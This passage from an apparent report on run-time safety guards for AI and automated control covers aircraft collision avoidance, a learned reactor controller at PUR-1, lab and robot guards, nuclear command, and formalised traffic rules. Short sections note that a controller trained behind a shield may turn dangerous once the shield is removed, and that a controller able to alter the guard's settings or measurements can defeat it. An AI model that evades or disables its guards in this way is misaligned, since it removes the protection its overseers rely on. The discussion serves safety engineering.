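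The ranking makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* and found that their trust depended mainly on the system's ability to avoid false alarms. In another study, a pilot predicted that pilots would probably turn the system off after a single needless recovery.

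The designers therefore measured how late a recovery had to begin for pilots to accept it. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began in the last 1.5 seconds in which it could still work, so the system has to act within that window.

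In tests that ended in 2010, Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Shapiro. Even if those tests were typical of real emergencies, the results would be statistically compatible with a failure rate of about 1 in 560. The record in service is more persuasive. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The pages are undated, so one count may be older. Both pilot counts exceed the 10 lives the Air Force had expected the system to save over the remaining service life of its F-16s.

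The system is designed to prevent pilots from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, which accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot fatalities, according to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. Neither count of saves comes with a rate of unwanted recoveries in service, so the evidence that the system rarely interferes comes mainly from testing.

### Training behind a shield

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error, which is risky on a real machine. As an alternative to penalties in the reward, which don't guarantee safety, Hobbs and colleagues describe placing a shield between the learner and the machine during training. The learner can then try any command, and the shield replaces the unsafe ones. They consider the best way to do this an open research question.

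Suppose the developers of the invented reactor reward output alone and train its controller behind a shield. If the controller commands the fastest possible rise at 107.9%, the shield blocks the command and nothing bad happens, so training does not discourage the controller from issuing it again. The controller may then perform well with the shield but become dangerous if someone removes it. The developers could subtract points for each intervention, but they would again have to decide how much output to give up for safety.

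Lyons and colleagues have a similar concern about human pilots, who may fly more aggressively if they believe that Auto GCAS will always save them. The display that warns of an approaching recovery could also help them fly closer to the ground. The designers had assumed that pilots would fly as they did before.

### A proposal for automated laboratories

*Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes guards for self-driving laboratories, in which an AI system plans experiments and robots carry them out. The AI system sends its requests to a safety kernel, a smaller program that decides whether they may proceed. The kernel records the request, reserves the equipment and simulates the operation on a digital twin, a computer model of the laboratory. If the simulated operation stays within the limits, the robots carry it out while sensors watch for deviations. Control barrier functions, running on separate hardware,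 can still modify the commands.

In one example, the planner proposes adding a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts that the temperature will spike to 300°C, more than the cooling system can handle, so the kernel rejects the request. The planner then proposes adding it drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the kernel accepts. This check works like a shield, blocking the unsafe command before it runs. Once all the catalyst is in the vessel, it may be too late for any command to prevent a runaway reaction.

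The theorem behind the barrier functions comes from earlier work in control theory. Under it, a system stays within its limits if the function meets certain conditions, the model is right and the controls have enough influence on the process. *Safe-SDL* does not show that these assumptions hold in a particular laboratory. It describes the safety kernel as "amenable to formal verification", a much weaker claim than that the kernel has been verified. It also defines measures such as the incident rate and the share of safe operations that the guard wrongly rejects, but gives no values for them. It calls the catalyst case a documented intervention, but leaves empirical deployment results to future versions. For now, the design is plausible and has a proved component, but it has been tested much less than Auto GCAS.

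### What a guard needs

A guard needs a trustworthy measurement. If the hypothetical reactor's meter reads 3 points low, the guard orders a shutdown when actual power is 110%, and power may reach 113%. With Auto GCAS, a navigation failure could in principle make the aircraft roll upside down and pull towards the ground, so the system monitors the equipment it relies on and will not intervene if something fails. *Safe-SDL* describes a chemistry system that misidentified a by-product as its target because its instrument could not distinguish two substances with the same mass. The system then used the wrong substance in the next reactions. A guard that relied on the same instrument would have made the same mistake, and the remedy was to add a second kind of measurement.

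The guard also needs a safe state to bring the system to. A car can stop, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, so its backup might be to circle in clear airspace. This affects what a guard should do when its sensors fail. A reactor guard can order a shutdown, provided the cooling works, whereas Auto GCAS has to leave the aircraft to the pilot, who may be unconscious. Two guards may also require incompatible actions. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area. One design deals with the more critical danger first, even if that takes the aircraft over the boundary. A combined guard might find a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

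The guard must have enough time to act. If the process can go from normal operation to disaster before the guard's next reading, no switching point will help. *Safe-SDL* mentions a way of making materials that heats them above 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds, far too fast for a person to intervene. For such processes, it recommends limiting the danger in advance, for example by restricting the total energy available.

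Finally, the guard must be independent of the controller. A controller that can change the guard's settings, alter its measurements or send commands that bypass it can defeat it, whether or not anyone intended this. A legitimate override can also defeat the guard. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes Mark Skoog, who worked on early tests of automatic ground collision avoidance. When pilots could always override the system, a 0.3-second override made the aircraft lose hundreds of extra feet of altitude. The test team concluded that giving pilots total override would reduce their protection. The system that entered service still lets the pilot interrupt a recovery, because the designers also had to protect pilots from a faulty guard.

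In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) applies this idea to nuclear control rooms and asks whether people can use AI safely even if the AI is not safe. If a separate, traditional safety system limits the consequences of a failure, the safety claim can depend on that system instead of on the AI. Nuclear engineers make such systems dependable by using different kinds of equipment, analogue backups and formal methods. Bye also asks whether AI might introduce new common causes of failure. For example, a controller and guard that share a power supply or a faulty software library could fail together.

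### The cost of caution

Each allowance for error moves the guard's switching point further into the normal operating range. Allowing for a rise of 3 points a second lowers the invented reactor's switching point to 105.5%, and a calculation that takes half a second lowers it to 110 − 3 × 2 = 104%. A harmless fluctuation is then more likely to cause a shutdown. Each unnecessary shutdown loses the owners electricity. It also carries some risk, because the plant then depends on the equipment that removes decay heat.

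How much caution is worthwhile depends on how disruptive an intervention is. Hobbs and colleagues compare Auto GCAS with a lift door that reopens when it detects someone in the way. Needless reopening is a small inconvenience, so designers can make the door very sensitive, but a needless recovery by Auto GCAS may ruin a fighter's mission.

The guard also needs a rule for handing control back. If it does so as soon as power drops below 107%, the controller may immediately raise power again and trigger another intervention, and the repeated switching can wear out equipment. The engineers could instead require power to fall to 100%, or require a person to approve the controller's restart. This stops the cycle but keeps the controller out of action for longer.

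Even a guard that intervenes correctly every time can prevent the system from doing its job. *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2021) describes a formally verified fallback controller for avoiding aircraft collisions. Because the fallback and the main controller might interfere with each other and keep the aircraft from reaching its goal, the team also worked on verifying small learned controllers directly. This brings back the difficulty of checking a network but may reduce the need for a fallback to intervene.

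*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier guards focus on immediate dangers such as collisions or leaving the road. It proposes also checking whether a command leaves the vehicle able to complete its mission, which includes reaching its checkpoints, avoiding restricted areas and staying within its remaining budget. Without this check, a guard could approve a series of detours that each avoid collisions but together leave the vehicle without enough charge to finish its route.

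## AI in nuclear plants and nuclear command

Nuclear engineers have begun testing a machine-learned controller with a conventional safeguard on a working reactor. In July 2026, a team from Idaho National Laboratory, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Purdue University announced that it had adjusted the power of PUR-1, Purdue's research reactor, remotely and partly with AI.

### A learned controller on a real reactor

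Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes a system that linked computers in Idaho, Purdue University's reactor in Indiana and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia in real time. The software calculated how to move an auxiliary control rod and sent the instructions to the reactor. The team first used an ordinary automatic control loop, then made it more autonomous with a reinforcement learning model that ran inside a simulation of the reactor's physics. The model's task was to hold power steady and smooth out small fluctuations. Nobody at Purdue moved the rods by hand.

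The reactor's safety systems kept full control throughout, so the safety argument doesn't depend on the learned model. The announcement doesn't mention any formal verification of the model. The invented reactor has the same arrangement, with a shutdown at 107% that protects the plant whatever the controller commands.

However, PUR-1 is far smaller than a power plant. It is a 12-kilowatt reactor that ran at 1 kilowatt, according to Power Magazine's *Fully Digital Nuclear I&C Upgrade Gets 'Unprecedented' NRC License*. A large reactor produces about 250,000 times as much heat as PUR-1 would at full power. Just after a shutdown from full power, PUR-1's decay heat would be less than 1 kilowatt, which the pool around its core can absorb without pumps. Stopping the reaction therefore makes PUR-1 safe almost at once, whereas at Three Mile Island and Fukushima, decay heat melted the cores after the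 reaction had stopped as planned.

A large reactor is also harder to control. Changes in power change the temperature of the fuel and water, which affects the rate of the reaction. They also change the amount of xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons. Xenon keeps building up for hours after a power reduction, so a command can have its largest effect hours after the controller issues it. Both effects are tiny at 1 kilowatt, so success at PUR-1 is weak evidence that a learned controller could manage them in a large reactor.

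The announcement gives no figures for the length of the test, the size of the remaining fluctuations or the number of times the protection system intervened. The number of interventions would be especially useful because it would show how much the experiment relied on that system.

Remote control also weakens one of the six conditions that make reactors a good case for formal specification. The condition is that few unpredictable people or adversaries can affect the system, and a plant's fences and guards don't protect a cloud service in another state. Purdue University acknowledges that remote operation would need communications secure against attack. Few US plants could copy the experiment soon. PUR-1 has had fully digital controls since 2019 and is the only all-digital reactor the NRC has licensed, while digital technology in other US reactors is mostly limited to sensors.

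### A robot that has to stop

Robots can inspect places where radiation or unstable structures endanger people. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a guard built for such a robot and follows one safety requirement from English to laboratory trials. The four-wheeled robot navigates with standard software and a laser scanner, but the software can move it unsafely when readings are noisy or its position is misjudged. The safety requirement is that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres.

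The guard is a separate program whose only rule is to order a stop if something is too close. Another component sits between the navigation software and the motors. It passes commands on unchanged until the guard orders a stop, and then replaces every command with zero speed.

Benjumea and colleagues used FRET, NASA's requirements tool, to turn the requirement into temporal logic. Their model checker could not express timing, so "immediately" became "eventually":

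G (too_close → F stopped)

Like the reactor formula without a time window, this one allows any delay. The researchers acknowledge this weakness and leave checking the timing to future work.

The formula is also weaker than it looks. The model checker verified only that whenever the guard believes the robot is too close to something, the guard eventually believes the robot has stopped. The program adds the belief "stopped" immediately after sending the stop command, without measuring whether the wheels have stopped. The valve indicator at Three Mile Island had a similar flaw, since it showed the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's actual position.

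A second proof covers the component that passes commands to the motors. Benjumea and colleagues modelled it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that it outputs zero speed whenever a stop request is in force and otherwise passes commands on unchanged. The robot runs a Python version, so the proof applies only as far as the two versions match.

The trials therefore provide the only evidence that the robot stops promptly. In a simulated nuclear waste store, the robot had to visit three inspection points and return. The guard intervened so often that the researchers adjusted the navigation software, and the guard still intervened several times afterwards. In the laboratory, the researchers moved cones and barrels away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold.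 The researchers do not report the number of trials or how close the robot came to the obstacles.

The second figure, 5 centimetres, is so small that a robot moving at half a metre a second can cover that distance between two readings if its scanner takes ten a second. The robot could then hit a barrel without violating the requirement, which applies only once it has detected the obstacle. An engineer who worked back from the collision, as with the reactor's 107% setting, would calculate the distance from the robot's top speed, the scanning interval and the braking distance.

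Benjumea and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept. They say a simple hardware cut-off could do the same job, and they hope to verify more complex behaviour, such as returning to a door. They also note that stopping is not always safe, since the robot may stop somewhere hazardous. In the prototype, the guard and the navigation software share a computer and a laser scanner, so a single fault could disable both. The full design would separate them.

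### Assistants that only advise

Most AI in American nuclear plants has no authority over equipment. In August 2026, the California company Atomic Canyon and three industry organisations made the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) available to the US fleet. It helps staff find and use information in huge collections of documents, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* reports that its developers tested it for six months with early users including Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an *IEEE Spectrum* report that nearly all 94 US reactors had the chance to integrate AI into their operations in 2026, and that most did so.

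An engineer may act on a wrong answer from an assistant that searches documents, even though the assistant cannot move a control rod. A formal specification could cover part of this risk. For example, it could require every limit the assistant quotes to match the current version of the cited document, which ordinary software can check. It is much harder to specify which document is right for the engineer's problem.

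Advice can also turn into control without any change to the software. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US NRC warn that people may stop checking a system that is usually right. They give the example of an AI system that analyses a turbine's maintenance records and recommends dropping some of the work. The turbine may then stop unexpectedly more often. Each stop can trigger a reactor shutdown and put extra demand on the protection system, even though the AI has no access to the plant's controls.

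### What regulators ask for

The three regulators sort uses of AI by how much a failure would matter and how independently the AI acts. They number the resulting regions from one to four:

| | AI helps people decide | AI acts with little or no human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety** | 1. Most flexibility | 2. Less time for people to correct a fault |
| **Failure could seriously affect safety** | 3. People must check the output thoroughly before using it | 4. The AI must work properly, or a more robust system must limit the harm |

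The PUR-1 experiment probably belongs in region two, because the reactor is small and its protection system was independent. The regulators' example for region four is an AI-optimised algorithm for control and protection. The regulators think some uses may have such serious consequences that using AI would be very hard to justify.

The paper sets no requirements. It notes that no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail, and that testing alone cannot give significant assurance for most AI systems. It therefore suggests that developers put conventional limits on what the AI can receive and output, so that trust depends on the surrounding system. A run-time guard applies the same reasoning, and it works only where engineers can specify which outputs are safe.

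Engineers often can't fully specify how an AI system should behave, according to Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the British safety consultancy for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Adelard calls this general lack of specification a basic problem with current AI. In conventional assurance, engineers compare a system's behaviour with a specification that they assume is complete. Developers tend to use AI for tasks where nobody can write one, such as recognising a person in an image. The training data then has to serve as the specification, and it may not match what the designers meant. Adelard adds that if engineers could state the correct output for every input, they could probably build the system without AI.

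That argument applies to complete descriptions of what a component should do. A safety limit such as "power never exceeds 110%" requires much less. It leaves open which of many acceptable commands the controller should give, so a learned controller can still be useful for choosing among them. Adelard recommends analysing the whole system before the AI component, which fits this distinction. The lack of a specification is most serious for a component such as a camera system that warns of people in a danger area, because the safety of the whole system depends on its answer being right and there may be no simpler device that can check it.

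Adelard finds that AI makes both parts of the UK's approach to safety-related computers harder to apply. Developers must show that they followed good practice at every stage, but good practice for AI is still changing quickly. Independent assessors must also build confidence in the finished product, but for a complex trained model they can often do little more than test it as a black box.

The NRC has not yet issued a comparable set of technical rules for AI. According to its account of the project, it began assessing in June 2023 whether its existing regulations and guidance could accommodate AI. Its current AI page lists a strategic plan from September 2025 and a public workshop in September 2026. Some existing guidance will not fit plants that run themselves. Nuclear Engineering International describes gaps in guides that assume people will take manual actions, carry out periodic tests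 and need breathable air in the control room.

In November 2026, the NRC published draft revisions to its guidance on digital upgrades (Headwaters Wire, *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance*, 2026). The draft removes wording that seemed to rule out digital changes to reactor protection systems. This change does not concern AI, but it may matter sooner than more conspicuous ones. The case for letting AI control a reactor depends on the protection system, and moving that system to software makes checks such as those at Darlington more important.

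The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes AI adoption in nuclear power as pilot projects and limited deployment in *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025). That description already looks dated for document assistants in the United States, but it still fits AI with control authority. The IAEA scheduled a further meeting on AI in nuclear operations for 30 November to 4 December 2026. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency has had regulators and industry work through a mock safety case for AI that monitors a plant in real time, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). The agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* lists several layers of defence as one way to manage the remaining risks.

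At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented a more ambitious plan to use AI in its Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System (ADANES). In such a reactor, a particle accelerator supplies the neutrons that keep the reaction going, so the reaction dies away when the beam stops. *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026) describes five layers of AI for use from design to maintenance, including "physics-native world models", control of physical systems and coordination of AI agents. The world models could serve as environment models in a safety argument if someone established their limits. The article mentions a planned platform for engineering tests but no trial results, so the plan is not evidence of feasibility.

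### Limits on accidental detonation

Nuclear weapons have some of the strictest numerical safety requirements for any machine. In 1968, Carl Walske, a Pentagon official responsible for atomic weapons, set limits for US warheads that have not yet received the signals to arm. The chance of an accidental nuclear detonation must not exceed

- one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime, in normal storage and handling;
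- one in a million per accident, in abnormal conditions such as a fire or a plane crash.

A related requirement is that if the conventional explosive around the nuclear material starts to explode at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield equivalent to more than four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

Engineers cannot test the second limit by setting fire to millions of warheads, so they make the weapon's safety depend on a few features they can test separately. A barrier keeps stray electricity away from the detonators. A switch in the barrier, called a strong link, closes only after it receives a particular pattern of signals that an accident is very unlikely to produce. Another part, called a weak link, is essential for detonation but fails at a lower temperature than the strong link, so in a fire the weapon should stop working before its barrier gives way. If a weapon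 has two independent strong links, and each would fail in one accident in a thousand, both would fail in one in a million.

This resembles the reactor case because the harm has an exact definition, the relevant physics is well understood, and a disabled weapon is safe from detonation. The one-in-a-million figure still assumes that the two strong links fail independently, and it would be far too low if a crash crushed both at once.

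The limits also leave out some harms. In January 1968, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. The bombs' conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium over the ice, but there was no nuclear detonation. The same accident today would not violate the limits, and neither would a war that began by mistake. If a president orders an attack because of a false warning, the weapons receive the correct signals and detonate as designed.

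### Telling a real attack from a false alarm

Missile warning systems have produced false warnings several times. In November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on US warning displays as a large Soviet attack. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced warnings of incoming missiles whose number kept changing. In September 1983, sunlight reflected from clouds caused a Soviet satellite system to report the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he did not expect a real attack to begin with so few missiles.

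The specification "Report an attack if and only if there is one" is easy to write, but engineers can't check a system against it because no instrument measures whether an attack is happening. Satellites detect heat and radars detect objects, and someone has to infer what the readings mean. Engineers have little experience of how real attacks look to modern sensors, and an adversary would try to disguise an attack.

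The chance that an alarm is real also depends on politics. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning system detects every attack and produces a convincing false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on a given day is one in 10 million, about one alarm in 10,000 is real. In a severe crisis, the daily chance of an attack might rise to one in 1,000, and then about half of the alarms would be real. The sensor readings could be identical in both cases, and no instrument can measure the underlying chance of an attack.

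Armed forces therefore specify a procedure instead. The United States looks for confirmation from two different kinds of sensor, usually infrared satellites and ground radar, before it treats a warning as credible. In Jackson's terms, this rule is part of S, the specification of what the system does with its signals, and does not guarantee R, the requirement that leaders respond only to real attacks.

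AI could compare more data and find the cause of a false alarm sooner. That could give leaders more time, since a long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive and a president may have less than ten minutes to decide. But a learned model needs examples, and its developers would have many records of peaceful days but only simulations of nuclear attacks.

Doing nothing isn't a clearly acceptable fallback either. Nuclear planners want weapons never to be used without a valid order and always to work when there is one. The first requirement is a safety property, and permanently disabling every weapon would satisfy it. Planners reject this because they believe deterrence requires weapons that work when ordered. A guard that blocked launches whenever the evidence was doubtful would make accidental war less likely, but an enemy might then try to create doubt.

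### A number for accidental launch

Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan, specialists in nuclear policy, argued in *War on the Rocks* in 2024 that governments should manage AI in nuclear command as regulators manage risk in civil nuclear power, and should set a quantitative limit on the probability of an accidental launch. Such a limit is attractive because it applies whether the fault lies in an AI model, an old computer or a tired officer. Anyone who proposes a new system must also say how it would change the risk.

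A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose one serious false alarm occurs each year, a second kind of sensor wrongly confirms one in 1,000 of them, and leaders would launch in response to one in 100 confirmed alarms. The chance of a mistaken launch is then 1 in 100,000 a year. Now suppose the military uses one AI model to interpret the data from both kinds of sensor. If the same errors affect its reading of both, it might wrongly confirm one false alarm in ten. The annual risk would then rise to 1 in 1,000, even if the model is more accurate on average than the software it replaced, so planners who looked only at accuracy might miss the increase.

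The main objection is that nobody can measure these probabilities well enough to enforce a limit. About 65 years without a mistaken launch of long-range missiles is statistically compatible with a risk of up to about 4.6% a year. Analysts can estimate each part of the risk separately, but they have almost no data on how leaders respond to confirmed alarms in a crisis. The CNSC, ONR and NRC found that no method can quantify an AI component's failure probability. That finding also applies to nuclear command, which has less data and more adversaries than nuclear plants do.

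Civil nuclear power also gives reasons for caution about calculated risks. The NRC uses a benchmark of one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years. Commercial reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five cores have melted at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. The comparison is rough because many of those years came from older or foreign designs that never had to meet the US benchmark. Civil regulators can learn from these accidents and inspect the plants, but nuclear command has no independent regulator with comparable powers, and a government could adopt an estimate that understates the risk and that outsiders cannot examine.

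These objections are strong against using a single number as proof of safety, but weaker against using the calculation to compare designs. The conclusion that a shared model removes the protection a second sensor would add does not depend on the exact figures.

### A human decision

The alternative is to require that people keep control. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

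Part of this rule is easy to formalise:

G (launch → authorised)

One specification for nuclear command is that no launch happens without a valid order from a person with the power to give it. Engineers can enforce much of it with codes and locks, and they can check that no software component can produce the codes. Governments can adopt it without agreeing on any probability. Requiring a person's order also means that someone may notice something no designer anticipated, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

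However, the formula is also true of a run in which a false warning appears, an AI system recommends retaliation with 99% confidence, and a president approves it two minutes later. The rule controls who decides but not what that person believes, which may be where the danger lies. The words "informing" and "in the loop" in the US commitment are meant to cover earlier steps too, but they have no exact meaning. Software has interpreted warning data for decades, including the data that Petrov saw, so a rule against all automation in warning would ban systems that already exist.

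People are also unreliable as a check. Adelard argues that human supervision works only if the supervisor can recognise when to intervene and can still bring the system to a safe state. It also warns that organisations may use the human in the loop as a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for problems they could not have diagnosed. A president with a few minutes to decide and no independent view of the sensors is similarly poorly placed to diagnose a problem. Petrov's success doesn't show how often other officers would have made the same choice.

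The human-control rule is still worth having because it excludes fully automatic launch and others can understand it. But it needs additional requirements on the information that reaches the decision-maker. For example, engineers could specify precisely that no single component may be able to produce a warning on both sensor channels. This requirement would rule out the shared AI model in the invented calculation, and engineers could check it against a diagram of the system, much as VTT's analysts check the control logic of reactors. Other governments would have to trust the result, since no nuclear power is likely to show a rival the diagram.

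## Road traffic: rules that can be formalised only in part

Road traffic meets about half of the six conditions that make reactors suitable for formal specification. Instruments can measure speed and distance, physics limits how quickly a car can stop, and a stopped car is usually safe. But people on public roads are unpredictable, no carmaker controls who uses those roads, and traffic law relies on imprecise words such as "reasonable" for many decisions. Researchers have made the most progress on formalising rules about the distance between vehicles.

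### A safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology. They accept that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash, because a car with others on every side can't escape if one of them steers into it. RSS aims for a weaker guarantee, that the car never causes a crash. It formalises five common-sense rules, which cover following, cutting in, right of way, poor visibility and avoiding crashes that others would cause.

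The rule about following leads to a formula. In the worst case, the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The car behind takes a reaction time ρ to respond and may still be accelerating at a rate a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b. If it starts at speed v, it travels vρ + ½aρ² before braking and (v + aρ)²/2b while braking. The front car, with speed w and maximum braking B, travels w²/2B before it stops. The gap has to cover the difference:

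d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car reacts in 1 second, accelerates by at most 2 m/s² until then, and afterwards brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The safe gap is then

20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

We only need to compare where the two cars stop. The front car brakes harder, so after their speeds become equal, it is slower than the rear car and the gap shrinks until both have stopped, which means that if the cars aren't touching then, they didn't touch earlier.

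A proof by induction shows that a car following this rule never hits the one in front. Whenever the gap falls below the safe distance, the car must react within ρ and brake until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Each dangerous period therefore starts from a gap that was just large enough and ends without a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof for motion along a lane, using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover related to the one used to check ACAS X.

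RSS also lets a car calculate its response to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit on its acceleration. This works because no rule requires a car to speed up when another approaches from behind. Such a rule could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front, and the car would then have to consider all its neighbours together.

### Who chooses the numbers

The safe gap depends heavily on the assumed values:

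| Assumptions at 20 m/s | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| As above | 56.5 m |
| Rear car reacts in 0.5 s instead of 1 s | 40.4 m |
| Rear car brakes at 8 m/s² or more instead of 4 | 26.3 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 61.5 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 81.5 m |

Large gaps reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. If every car is 4.5 metres long and leaves a gap of 56.5 metres, about 1,180 cars an hour can pass along a lane at this speed, while a busy motorway lane carries roughly 2,000. Other drivers would also move into the gaps, and the automated car would have to drop back each time.

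Smaller gaps rely on more optimistic assumptions. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² when the model assumes a maximum of 8 m/s², a car following at 56.5 metres and braking at 4 m/s² will hit it at about 6 metres per second. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about the front car's braking was false. A front car that runs into a stationary lorry may stop more abruptly than it could by braking.

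Three of the four numbers describe the automated car itself, so its maker can test them, although braking also depends on the road surface. The fourth, the front car's maximum braking, is an assumption about someone else's vehicle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, with different ones for wet or icy roads.

The choice is partly social. RSS is meant to permit assertive driving but not aggressive driving, and *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the line between them depends on what a particular society accepts. In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard that lists the kinds of assumption a safety model should make about other road users, including how hard a car in front may brake. It doesn't set the values, so two companies could both follow the standard and keep very different distances.

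### Turning traffic law into formulas

RSS is a company's interpretation of a general legal duty to take care. In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff object that RSS has no legal basis because it doesn't derive from national law. Some researchers start from the traffic code instead.

One of the larger attempts to formalise traffic rules involved a carmaker, a law firm and a software company. Westhofen and colleagues, in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023), report that the team found more than 160 German rules relevant to motorway driving. Many of these only define terms. The team formalised 111 of the others, but only 62% of the 111 completely. The rest used terms that the team could define only in part or not at all, about half of which were vague legal concepts such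 as "to endanger".

German law, for example, requires a driver to "generally" leave enough distance to stop if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. Lawyers can't list every exception to "generally", so the team wrote one version of the rule to identify cases that certainly comply and a second to identify cases that certainly don't. The second version applies only to vehicles outside a convoy and moving faster than 10 metres per second. A car that follows too closely at 5 metres per second therefore gets neither verdict, and a person has to judge.

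Other researchers replaced vague words with numbers. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) studied German rules for dual carriageways in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues covered motorways in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, with the help of court decisions and lawyers. The table includes some of their choices and one from the later paper on intersections.

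| Idea in the law | Formal version |
|---|---|
| Overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed | At least 10 km/h faster, a figure from a court ruling about lorries |
| Traffic is dense | At least 8 other vehicles within 20 m |
| Don't impede the flow of traffic | Stay within 54 km/h of the permitted or recommended speed, unless a slow vehicle is in front |
| Don't endanger others at an intersection | Don't make another vehicle brake, and don't use the shared area within 1 s before it or 0.5 s after it |

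Rules with clear conditions were easier to translate, even when they had many exceptions. Passing on the right is illegal in Germany except in dense traffic, in towns and on certain lanes. Esterle and colleagues put such exceptions into the first half of a formula of the form G (conditions → required behaviour). Timing wasn't a serious obstacle either. The motorway rule on following distance gives a driver three seconds to restore the gap after another vehicle cuts in:

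G (vehicle_ahead ∧ ¬O₀₋₃ cut_in → safe_gap)

The symbol ∧ means "and", and O₀₋₃ means "at some moment in the last three seconds".

Esterle and colleagues also found two German rules that conflict. Traffic on the main carriageway has right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers in the continuing lane must let others in one at a time. The code doesn't state which rule takes precedence.

### How often drivers break the formal rules

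Maierhofer and colleagues checked their motorway rules against drone recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, each recorded for several seconds. About 63% of the vehicles kept the formal safe distance and 78% kept to the speed limit. Only 37% obeyed all the rules tested. At two intersections with traffic signs, about 90% of vehicles obeyed the stop rule. In most violations, the vehicle rolled slowly past the line or stopped slightly beyond it.

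Their safe distance was very lenient because they assumed an automated car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 10 m/s², almost as hard as the car in front. At 20 metres per second, these values give a safe gap of about 7 metres, an eighth of the RSS figure above. Human drivers react more slowly, so assuming human reaction times would have revealed even more violations.

Esterle and colleagues assumed a one-second reaction time and measured the share of time instead of the share of vehicles. Drivers were too close to the vehicle in front about 8% of the time in German recordings and 4% in Chinese ones. In both countries, roughly a quarter of lane changes left too little room for the vehicle behind.

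A high violation rate can mean that people drive badly, that the formula is too strict, or both, and recordings alone aren't enough to tell which. Recordings are still useful for checking the formula. Esterle and colleagues used them to find mistakes in their definitions, and they note that a violation rate near 100% would probably indicate an error in the formalisation.

Language models may reduce the labour of working through a traffic code. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, trained a system to match 310 provisions of Chinese law with 227 labels for road situations, such as "T-intersection". It found 95% of the labels that applied, but about a quarter of the labels it assigned were wrong. A small language model then extracted what a car must and must not do in a given situation. These requirements are written as text, and the evaluation measured how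 closely their wording matched human answers, so the results don't show how often a car using them would obey the law.

Jian and colleagues also used their method to monitor 20 automated driving systems that research institutions had entered in a competition. The cars drove on real roads among simulated vehicles and pedestrians. More than half failed to give way properly to road users with priority, and 85% crossed lane markings illegally. The organisers had designed the 15 test situations to provoke violations, so these figures aren't estimates of how often commercial robotaxis break the law. But they show that machine-readable rules can be used to find faults in cars that may never hit anything.

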